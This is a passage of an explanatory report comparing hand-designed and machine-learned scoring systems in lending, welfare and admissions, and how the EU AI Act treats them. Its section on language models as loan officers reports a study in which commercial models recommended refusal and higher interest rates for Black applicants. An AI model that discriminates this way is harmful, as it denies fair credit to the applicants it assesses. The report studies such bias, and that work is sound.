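| 2 | 6% | 7.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 18% | 19.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 27% | 25.5% | 10 | 40 |

A straight-line model predicts an average risk of 13.5% for both groups. A model that follows the curve predicts 12.6% for A and 14.4% for B, the true averages. Group membership is not an input to the curved model, and within each row the groups default at the same rate. B's predicted risk rises under the curved model because more of its members are at the extremes, where the straight line underestimates risk. Fuster and colleagues use a similar picture to explain their result.

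A scorecard could follow this curve as well as a forest, because banding would give each level of debt its own points. Lenders that already use well-banded scorecards might therefore see less of this effect when they switch. A forest would still have the advantage where the effect of one input depends on another.

The researchers also gave the models each borrower's race to tell the two explanations apart. If adding race improves the older model only slightly, then inferring race from other variables can explain only a small part of the newer model's advantage. The researchers attributed most of the increase in disparity to the newer model's flexibility.

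The order of these steps can affect the answer. In the example, adding group membership to the straight-line model would improve it, because the model could then raise its estimates for B by 0.9 points. Someone who took this step first would credit the improvement to group membership, although it would add nothing if the switch to the curve came first. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that the order matters but report that changing it did not alter their overall conclusions.

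Fuster and colleagues then estimated what lenders would do with the new predictions. They found that machine learning would probably raise mortgage approvals in every group but would affect interest rates unequally, and average rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Better prediction can raise approvals among people to whom a crude score gives the same risk. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a risk of default above 10%, and its old score puts 100 applicants at 12%, so it refuses them all. If a better model puts 50 of them at 6% and the other 50 at 18%, the lender can accept the first 50.

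These estimates come from a model of the mortgage market, not from records of what lenders did after switching. Default records exist only for people who got a mortgage, so predictions are less certain for the kind of applicant lenders used to refuse.

### British borrowers and thin files

Bono, Croxson and Giles found less change when they studied about 800,000 borrowers in the United Kingdom in 2021. They also simulated a switch from logistic regression to machine learning, using models that combine many decision trees. The new models were more accurate overall. With logistic regression, accuracy and error rates already differed between groups defined by sex, race, health and deprivation, and the switch neither removed these differences nor made them worse.

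Such differences persist partly because some people's credit files contain less information. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson showed that American credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers. They attributed most of the problem to these borrowers' often sparse credit files and little of it to the choice of model. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the disparity in mortgage approvals.

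A score can be perfectly calibrated and still have this fault. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a default risk of 4% and half a risk of 16%. In the first group, the files are detailed enough to tell the low-risk people from the high-risk people. In the second, the files are identical, so everyone gets the average risk of 10%. A lender with a cut-off of 8% will accept half of the first group and nobody from the second, although the groups are equally likely to repay. A random forest can't fix this, because it must give identical files the same score.

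Some people have too little credit history on file to get a score. In the Federal Reserve's sample, about 20% had neither of the two commercial scores it obtained. Black people, young people and residents of poorer areas were less likely than others to have been scored. The remedy is more information rather than a different technique, and the Federal Reserve suggested adding rent, other regular bills and immigrants' credit histories from abroad. FICO has also used traditional scorecard methods to build scores that include additional kinds of data.

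### Language models as loan officers

A language model can assess a loan application without being fitted to repayment records. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang tested this in 2024 by giving several commercial models real American mortgage applications and changing only the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended refusal more often, and suggested higher interest rates, for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans.

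Instructing the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. This is an unusually easy fix, but if one sentence can change the model's decisions this much, other sentences might also change them in ways the lender doesn't expect.

Joe Collier used the same method at St George's, and here it shows that the models' answers changed when the prompt stated race. Most real lenders would leave race out, and the experiment does not show how strongly hints such as a name or an address would affect a model. The models are also several generations old. Still, a scorecard with no line for race would have given the same score whatever race was stated. In this respect a language model is more like the housing administration's valuators, who formed an overall opinion that could include whatever they believed about a neighbourhood.

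### Why the studies disagree

The American and British studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. In the debt example, suppose a lender accepts anyone with an estimated risk of up to 10%. The straight line and the curve both accept the borrowers with debts of 1 or 2 and refuse the rest, so each group has 50 acceptances and the same errors under either model. A researcher who compared error rates, as Bono and colleagues did, would correctly report no change, while one who looked at interest rates based on estimated risk would correctly report a new gap of 1.8 percentage points between A and B.

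The populations also differ. The American study covered mortgages, which are large, long-term loans, while the British one drew on general credit files. A more flexible model hurts a group only if its members are concentrated among the borrowers the old model scored too generously, and there is no reason to expect this to be equally true of Black Americans with mortgages and minority borrowers in Britain.

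A third difference is the inputs, which some commercial comparisons change along with the technique. The American lender Upstart used machine learning together with data that traditional scores leave out. According to Brookings, the US consumer finance regulator found in 2019 that Upstart's model approved more loans, at lower interest rates, for every racial group. That result doesn't separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the extra data.

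It also doesn't show whether the gap in approval rates between groups narrowed or widened. If the rate rose from 50% to 60% in one group and from 30% to 33% in another, both groups would be better off, but the gap would have grown from 20 percentage points to 27.

More flexible models therefore don't seem to have consistently widened or narrowed disparities in lending. In the American mortgage estimates, disadvantaged groups did better on approvals but worse on price, and in Britain the differences in error rates stayed about the same. These studies all start from a fitted model, so they don't compare either technique with points chosen by judgement. The housing administration's grid shows that such points can be much worse in one respect, because it explicitly marked down neighbourhoods for the race of their residents, which none of the fitted scorecards described here did.

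## Whether bias is easier to find and repair in a written score

Anyone who read the housing administration's manual could see that mixed neighbourhoods lost points. Written scores generally seem to have this advantage, because people can spot unfair points and remove them. Yet DUO's three inputs went unchallenged for more than a decade. Researchers disagree about what makes bias easy to find, and some think being able to read the rule makes little difference.

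### Readable rules and recorded choices

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can follow. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Developers often try to explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation must sometimes give a different answer, since otherwise it could replace the original. Even when the answers match, the two models can reach them for different reasons. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an imitation of a model that uses only age and record might use race instead, and a judge could wrongly conclude that the original model rated a defendant high-risk because he is Black.

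With a readable model, people can catch mistakes themselves. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see it at once in a points table. Short tables also reduce clerical errors because they require fewer answers. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, 73% of defendants with 130 answers will have at least one error, compared with 5% of those with five.

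Rudin, however, defends readable trained models, not scores whose points officials choose. Her main example is a set of three rules, based on age and past crimes, that a program found in data.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out that, in general, nobody can tell what a program will do without running it, even by reading its code. To prove discrimination, an investigator can instead examine what went into the program and experiment with what comes out. Neither is possible with a hiring manager, who may lie about the reasons for a decision or may not know them.

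Kleinberg and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two programs. The *screener* turns facts about an applicant into a score, and the *trainer* produces the screener from past cases. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs, the training cases and the training method. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that any discrimination in the scores must come from these choices, and that an investigator can test each one. Suppose a police force trains a model to find recruits who will make many arrests. An investigator could retrain it to find recruits who build good relations with residents, and see how many more women it selects. If the force had deliberately built a poor model to keep women out, an outsider with the same data could expose this by training a more accurate one.

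All this is possible only if the employer or agency keeps the data and a record of its choices. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect.

"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" compares trained models with human judgement and does not discuss points tables. In its terms, a hand-designed score has a screener, which scores applicants, but no trainer, which builds the screener from data. Anyone who has the table can change one fact about an applicant and see how the score changes, as Joe Collier did at St George's. But to learn why a fact earns its points, an investigator has to ask the people who chose them, and their explanations may be no more reliable than a hiring manager's account of a hiring decision. If they wrote nothing down, the investigator has no label to question and no data for refitting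 the score.

A committee could avoid this by recording its purpose, its evidence and its reason for each line. Its table would then be easier to examine than most trained models.

### What people notice when they can see the points

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether readable models help people catch errors, using 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula had either two inputs or eight, depending on the participant. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same prediction for each one.

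People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what it would predict than people who saw an eight-input black box, but they didn't follow good predictions any more closely.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, which made it far too high. People who could see the formula should have been well placed to notice this.

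| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the bad prediction less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to the US average | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People guessed the price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the odd layout | People corrected it less, unless they saw the warning |

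The extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. A warning, or a guess made beforehand, drew their attention back to it. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so trained officials might do better.

The formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find its fault. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much weight it gave to bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. A published table may therefore be more useful to an auditor looking for weaknesses than to a caseworker with 40 files to finish that day.

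*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with loans, where the error was discrimination rather than an overpriced apartment. Its 350 participants judged whether applicants would repay on time, with advice from a logistic regression that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Each round had five men and five women, and the model predicted that three of the men but only two of the women would repay. For some participants, the model used the applicant's gender directly, while for others it used the applicant's university and marked down graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction, which is much like seeing the points in a written score.

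The chart helped people notice the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases it also made their own decisions less fair, because people who saw it approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart helped people rationalise the model's advice.

The researchers then told participants that the model had favoured men, and told some of them which universities were mostly female. Among people who had the university chart, this information made the bias more visible and the decisions fairer. People without the chart who learned both facts recognised the unfairness, but their decisions didn't become significantly fairer.

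The researchers invented the applicants' genders and universities, and a real proxy might be more or less obvious than a women's college. Still, the results fit the contrast between the explicit penalty at St George's and DUO's neutral-looking inputs.

### A health score that predicted cost

Researchers can find bias in a score without reading its formula. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a score that ranked American patients by their expected healthcare costs. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

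The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new label that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions a patient was likely to have. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

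Reading the finished model might not have revealed that its designers had chosen the wrong target, since points for past medical bills look reasonable in a score meant to find people who need care. Comparing the scores with patients' health, separately for each race, exposed the problem.

The repair was unusually effective because the mistake was confined to the label. A committee of doctors might have spread the same mistake across a written score, for example by giving points for each hospital visit, specialist and prescription, all of which depend on access to care as well as on illness. The committee would then have had to reconsider every line of the score, because there would have been no label to replace.

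### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to find and remove bias before a model could do any harm. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city built a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations and avoid bias.

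Smart Check was an Explainable Boosting Machine, the readable kind of trained model that researchers had tested in Kentucky. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and postcode. It also dropped age after objections from a council of welfare recipients and advocates, which later opposed the whole project. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model, found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice.

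The city also had to define fairness. It chose to compare the share of *everyone* in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The false positive rate is different because it counts only people whose applications were in order. The first version of the model gave these results.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
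|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes.

The city's measure was also less demanding than it sounds. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in this data had applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share in the second row to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

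The city ran the first version on recent applications, and staff re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies seldom do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

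To correct the model, the city *reweighted* the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. The city could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, and reverse these weights for the remaining applicants in each group. Each group would then have a weighted total of about 50 cases worth investigating and 50 not. An input that predicts the label only because it is linked to nationality no longer helps the model, so training gives it little weight. The city needs each person's nationality to calculate the weights, even though the finished model never uses it.

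On the test data, this removed almost all of the gap by nationality on the city's measure, but it widened the gap between groups in the share of wrong flags and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Still, the model now looked fairer than the caseworkers, and internal tests suggested that it was also more accurate. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

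In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was barely better at picking out applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000.

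Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. Chance may have played some part. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and women at a rate 22% higher. That would be 120 men and 146 women, and a gap at least that large would occur about one time in 12 even if the model treated men and women alike.

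It is also unclear whether the live model was fairer than the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, it fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two, but according to the Pulitzer Center account, a person reviewed the same applications. Either way, the model wrongly flagged the same groups that caseworkers had in the earlier test.

Smart Check had most of what both sides of the debate ask for. People could read the model, and the city had kept the code, the data and several versions of it. This, along with the city's willingness to test, helped the city detect bias in May 2022, before the model had affected any applicants. The repair then worked on old applications but failed on new ones.

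### Data on groups

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* explains that European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health, but generally not on age or gender. With either a points table or a neural network, a Dutch agency can therefore check fairly easily whether its score disadvantages women, but has much more trouble checking whether it disadvantages people of Moroccan descent.

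Some agencies have not looked. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias.

Amsterdam could not give journalists individual records because of its data protection obligations, so the journalists designed the tests and the city ran them. The city sent back only totals for applicants grouped in eight ways, such as by gender, citizenship and parenthood. An outsider could examine a hand-designed score in the same way. This arrangement requires some trust because the city could have sent false figures, though the journalists saw no sign that it had. The city's records were also incomplete, and it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to protect this sort of record.

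Even with good data, an auditor can miss a bias by checking one characteristic at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model corrected for migration background might still discriminate against migrant women. Suppose a score flags 20 of 100 native men, 10 of 100 native women, 10 of 100 migrant men and 20 of 100 migrant women. It flags 15% of men, women, natives and migrants alike, yet it flags migrant women twice as often as native women. Checking every combination of characteristics would reveal this, but as characteristics are added, the groups soon become too small to give reliable results.

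### Comparing the repairs

Once someone has found a bias, the available repairs depend partly on how people built the score.

| Repair | Hand-designed score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an input | Cross out a line and reset the cut-off | Retrain without it, though other inputs may take its place |
| Change the points | Edit the table | Seldom practical, except in readable models |
| Change the label | No label to change, so reconsider every line | Retrain on the new label |
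| Reweight and retrain | Possible only by turning it into a fitted scorecard | Possible if the training data record group membership |
| Stop using it | Return to human judgement or choose at random | The same |

Deleting an input from a written table takes minutes, and anyone can work out the result for a particular person. Suppose a court removes age from the table it uses to predict missed court dates. Nobody can then score more than 3, so with a cut-off of 3.5 everyone would go home without bail. If the court lowers the cut-off to 2.5, a 19-year-old with one missed date no longer faces bail, but a 60-year-old with two missed dates now does. The change shifts bail from younger to older people, but the court can't tell by how much without data on its defendants.

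Deleting a biased input can also discard useful information. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers whose letters of recommendation underrate students from one racial group. If the letters rate these students one point too low out of ten, a college that ignores the letters removes the bias but loses the other information in them. A model that has race as an input can learn from students' later grades to add the missing point. A committee could add it by hand, but only if someone had compared letters with grades for each group. Either correction treats applicants differently by race, which may be illegal. The improved scores in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's simplicity theorems raise the same difficulty, because they may also have to use group membership.

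A hand-designed score has its clearest advantage in *changing the points*, because an official can reduce one penalty and leave everything else alone. But the new number may be as much a guess as the old one. *Changing the label* has the best evidence behind it, from the health-cost score, but it works only when the label was the problem and a better one exists. A welfare office that doubts its investigators' verdicts may have no other labels to train on.

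Retraining can adjust hundreds of weights at once, which no committee could do by hand. Amsterdam's experience suggests that a retrained model needs a new test on live cases before anyone relies on it. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor, the researcher Hilde Weerts is more pessimistic, saying that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened.

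Abandoning a score is the surest way to end the harm it does, but something has to replace it. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought the city had avoided the uncomfortable fact that the old process was biased too. If the city chose 7% of applications by lottery, every group would face the same chance of a needless investigation, but it would find only about 7% of the faulty applications.

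## Whether the European Union's AI Act covers scores written by people

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias, while France's social security agency never audited its own. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require some organisations to look for bias in the systems they build. But the Act applies only to AI systems, so whether an organisation has this duty can depend on whether it chose the points in its scoring system by hand or used machine learning to set them.

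A law that regulates a kind of decision, such as a ban on refusing loans because of race, applies equally to a clerk, a points table and a neural network. A law on AI must first distinguish AI from other software, and none of its duties apply to a score that doesn't count as AI.

The Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, including university admissions, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that organisations may use AI for these purposes but must meet requirements such as accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirms that these requirements apply only to systems that qualify as AI, and that not every automated decision-making system qualifies.

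### The test of inference

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after its release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system need not adapt at all, and it has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that no human controlled or exactly specified. Most of these conditions therefore exclude very little, and whether a system meets the definition depends mainly on whether it infers. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) reach the same conclusion in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*

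Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives two accounts of inference that are hard to reconcile. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" ("natural persons" means human beings), which seems to describe a hand-designed score. But its list of techniques that make inference possible includes both machine learning and approaches that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded. People write the rules in those approaches too, a contradiction that the legal blog Data Protection Report points out.

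The Commission tried to clear this up in guidelines it published in February 2025 and finalized that July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. These are some of the Commission's examples.

| Type of system | Example | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Fraud detection trained on labelled transactions | Yes |
| Expert system | Early programs for medical diagnosis, built from doctors' knowledge | Yes |
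| Basic data processing | A database filter that follows fixed rules | No |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that rates positions by preset rules | No |
| Simple prediction | Last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast | No |

A points table is difficult to place in this list. A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂, the stroke score described at the start. Software that adds up those points draws a conclusion about a patient from doctors' knowledge, like the diagnosis programs, but it also follows fixed rules, like the database filter. The Commission also refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems" elsewhere in the same document, which adds to the confusion.

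One way to draw the line is by whether a program combines rules or only adds numbers, as a points table does. An expert system might have one rule that a fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis, and another that suspected meningitis calls for a particular test. It can combine them to recommend the test, although nobody wrote a rule linking the symptoms to it. This distinction fits the Commission's mention of deduction and "chaining", but the same passage also lists sorting, searching and matching, which any database can do. Data Protection Report reads the guidelines as excluding basic rules and including complex ones, whoever wrote them, and finds no clear boundary between the two.

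### The dispute over logistic regression

Fitted scorecards raise a different difficulty, because a statistical procedure sets their points. The first draft of the Act listed the techniques that counted as AI, including general statistical methods. Critics objected that the list would cover a lot of conventional software. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, a later draft dropped the list but named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The final text doesn't mention logistic regression.

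Banks and other lenders cared whether the Act's definition of an AI system covered logistic regression because they commonly use it for credit scoring. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 5 February 2025 that a dispute between Commission departments over this technique had delayed the guidelines on the definition. The guidelines came out the next day. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector had asked.

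The Commission's text is not entirely clear. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve, speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and suggests that many years of use may be a sign that a system does not go beyond it.

Read literally, the paragraph is about software that helps a regression run faster, and a lender's scorecard doesn't do that. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, makes this argument in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It cites paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts changes that improve a system's computing performance with changes to its "decision making models". A regression that helps decide who gets a benefit belongs in the second category,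 so ICCL concludes that the Act covers it.

ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasons. It argues that under Recital 12, the ability to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing, so any model with that ability must go beyond it. It also argues that how long people have used a technique shouldn't matter. ICCL seems right on both points, but the Commission kept the disputed sentences in the July version. If the common reading of paragraph 42 is correct, the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but doesn't cover one of the main techniques for doing it.

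### Levels of inference

Poretschkin and Naeven, who work at a German research institute, try to make the question more precise with a five-level framework for how much of a rule comes from the data.

| Level | What the data decide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hard-coded rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people fixed | Logistic regression on inputs that people chose |
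| 2 | Which of several ready-made options to use | Regression in which a program picks the inputs |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees |
| 4 | How to represent the facts themselves | Neural networks, language models |

The table for missed court dates would be at Level 1 if people chose its age bands as well as its inputs. Jung and colleagues moved to Level 2 when they let a program pick the inputs. The Federal Reserve's scorecard is at Level 3 because a program divided each input into bands, much as a decision tree would.

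In this framework, Level 0 is certainly not AI, and Levels 3 and 4 have the capability to infer. Levels 1 and 2 are uncertain. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, Level 1 is probably outside the Act and Level 2 is borderline. But a lawyer could argue that fitting any numbers to data "derives" a model from the data, in the words of Recital 12, which would make even Level 1 AI.

Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards to see what the levels mean in practice. The scorecards predicted which borrowers would fall more than 90 days behind with a payment. Poretschkin and Naeven used 70% of a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to build them. The dataset had ten facts about each borrower, but they dropped age and number of dependants for ethical reasons.

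The researchers built the first scorecard much as the Federal Reserve built its own, using a decision tree to choose the bands and a program to choose the inputs. For the second, they chose the bands and inputs themselves after looking at tables of each band's default rate. In both scorecards, every band had to contain at least 5% of borrowers, and for most inputs the risk had to rise or fall steadily from band to band.

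The remaining steps were the same for both. Each band got a "weight of evidence":

WoE = ln(share of good payers in the band / share of bad payers in the band)

For borrowers with two or more payments 30 to 59 days late in the past two years, the value was −1.895, meaning bad payers were 6.7 times as likely as good payers to be in that band. A logistic regression on these values then set the points, scaled so that 20 extra points doubled the odds of repayment.

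| Fact about the borrower | Program chose the bands | People chose the bands |
|---|---|---|
| No payment 30–59 days late | 8 | 8 |
| One such payment | −13 | −14 |
| Two or more | −28 | −29 |
| Monthly income of 3,200 | −5 | −2 |
| Monthly income of 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly income of 8,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Monthly income of 12,000 | 6 | 5 |

The first scorecard ranked a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't 85.2% of the time, and the second did so 85.0% of the time. Yet Poretschkin and Naeven place the first at Level 3 and the second at Level 1, because they give a system the level of its highest-level component. The first therefore counts as AI under the Act, while the second may not. An inspector who looked only at the final regression would miss this difference, so Poretschkin and Naeven argue that regulators have to examine the whole process of building a score.

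Experts can also move a scorecard down the levels. If an analyst merges two of the tree's bands because they earn the same points, the structure still comes from the data and the scorecard stays at Level 3. If the analyst throws out the tree's bands and sets new ones, Poretschkin and Naeven consider the capability to infer destroyed. (If a program still picked the inputs, the scorecard would presumably remain at Level 2.)

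The second scorecard's bands also depended a good deal on the data. The researchers looked at default rates and moved the cuts, trying to find the bands that best separated good payers from bad ones. They did by eye roughly what the tree did by calculation. Whether people or software set the bands makes no difference to a rejected borrower, but it may determine whether the lender has any duties under the Act.

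The boundary between the levels is not sharp either. If a program can cut a scale from 0 to 100 only at whole numbers, there are 99 places to make one cut and 4,851 ways to make two. Poretschkin and Naeven would treat a choice this small as Level 2. With five cuts there are more than 71 million possibilities, and the program is in effect constructing the bands.

### St George's, DUO and a lender's scorecard

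Suppose that three of the scores described earlier were in use in the EU today, with the high-risk duties in force.

| | On the high-risk list? | Level | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| St George's admissions program | Yes | 0, or 1 if past data set some points | Probably not, but arguable |
| DUO's formula | Probably | 0 | Almost certainly not |
| Logistic credit scorecard | Yes | 1 to 3 | Disputed at Levels 1 and 2, yes at 3 |

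The St George's program is harder to classify than the other hand-written system. Franglen wrote its rules himself, which suggests that the exclusion applies. However, he wrote them to reproduce the judgement of experienced selectors, and the Commission counts early diagnosis programs as AI because they encode the knowledge of medical experts. Poretschkin and Naeven's levels don't help here, since their framework covers only systems that learn from data. The Act probably would not cover the program, because it added and subtracted points by rules a person had set. That would be a strange result, though, since the program explicitly penalised foreign names and the Act is meant to protect people from biased software.

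DUO's formula matches the wording of the exclusion almost exactly, because officials set every number from experience and the software only multiplied and added. The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, which it describes as experience-based methods that apply predefined rules.

The auditors who examined DUO nevertheless list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit such profiling, which appears to be wrong. DUO stopped using the score in 2023, before the Act became law. The Act's bans also apply only to AI systems, and the formula almost certainly wasn't one. Even a trained model with the same purpose would probably be legal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, and the two closest to DUO's are social scoring and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. But in its draft on high-risk systems, the Commission treats AI that flags benefit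 applications for a fraud investigation as high-risk, so agencies may use it if they meet the requirements.

If DUO had trained its score, the system would probably have been high-risk under the same draft. An AI system that flags applications is high-risk even if a caseworker then makes the decision. The Commission's list of essential benefits doesn't mention student grants, but it is only illustrative and includes housing and family benefits. Rotterdam's trained model would clearly be subject to the full duties for high-risk systems, while DUO's formula would be subject to none of them, although it produced a disparity of the same general order.

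### The position in late 2026

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

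Some scorecards may stay outside the rules for longer. As first passed, the Act exempted high-risk systems already in use before 2 August 2026 unless their design later changed significantly. Public authorities, however, had to comply by August 2030. The Commission repeated these dates in its May 2026 draft, before lawmakers adopted the amendments.

The amendments to the Act appear to leave the definition of an AI system unchanged. The definition is in point 1 of Article 3, and the amendments to that article begin at point 14 in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page. The Commission's website still refers readers to the 2025 guidelines.

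Newer guidance has not resolved the argument over regression. The draft guidance on high-risk systems discusses credit scoring at length without mentioning regression, and relies on the earlier guidelines for what counts as AI. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. In November, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) described a method for EU-funded researchers to rate the likelihood and severity of an AI system's effects on each fundamental right. The method may help a lender that already knows its scorecard counts as AI.

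One of the July amendments widens the difference between how the Act treats trained and written scores. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new regulation extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk AI, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Lawmakers cited risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of where such bias could arise. The permission doesn't cover scores that aren't AI. An agency with a trained model could rely on the permission to check how the model treats people of Moroccan descent, but an agency with a formula like DUO's would need another legal basis for the same check.

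### Whether the exclusion makes sense

The main argument for excluding human-written rules is that almost all software consists of them. Without the exclusion, a payroll program or a spreadsheet that checks whether a family's income is below a legal limit might count as AI. The law firm Linklaters thinks the guidelines should at least give businesses some assurance that many "traditional" computing systems are out of scope. Data Protection Report suggests that long-established methods may also be excluded because the Act is aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand.

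Neither argument is conclusive. The high-risk duties apply only to listed uses, so a payroll program that only calculates wages wouldn't face them even under a much wider definition. That definition would still cover some simple programs within the listed uses, such as the income check, but the Act already exempts AI systems that perform narrow procedural tasks and don't profile people. Lawmakers could have given the same exemption to systems that use rules written by people. DUO's long use of its formula also shows that familiarity is a poor guide to risk.

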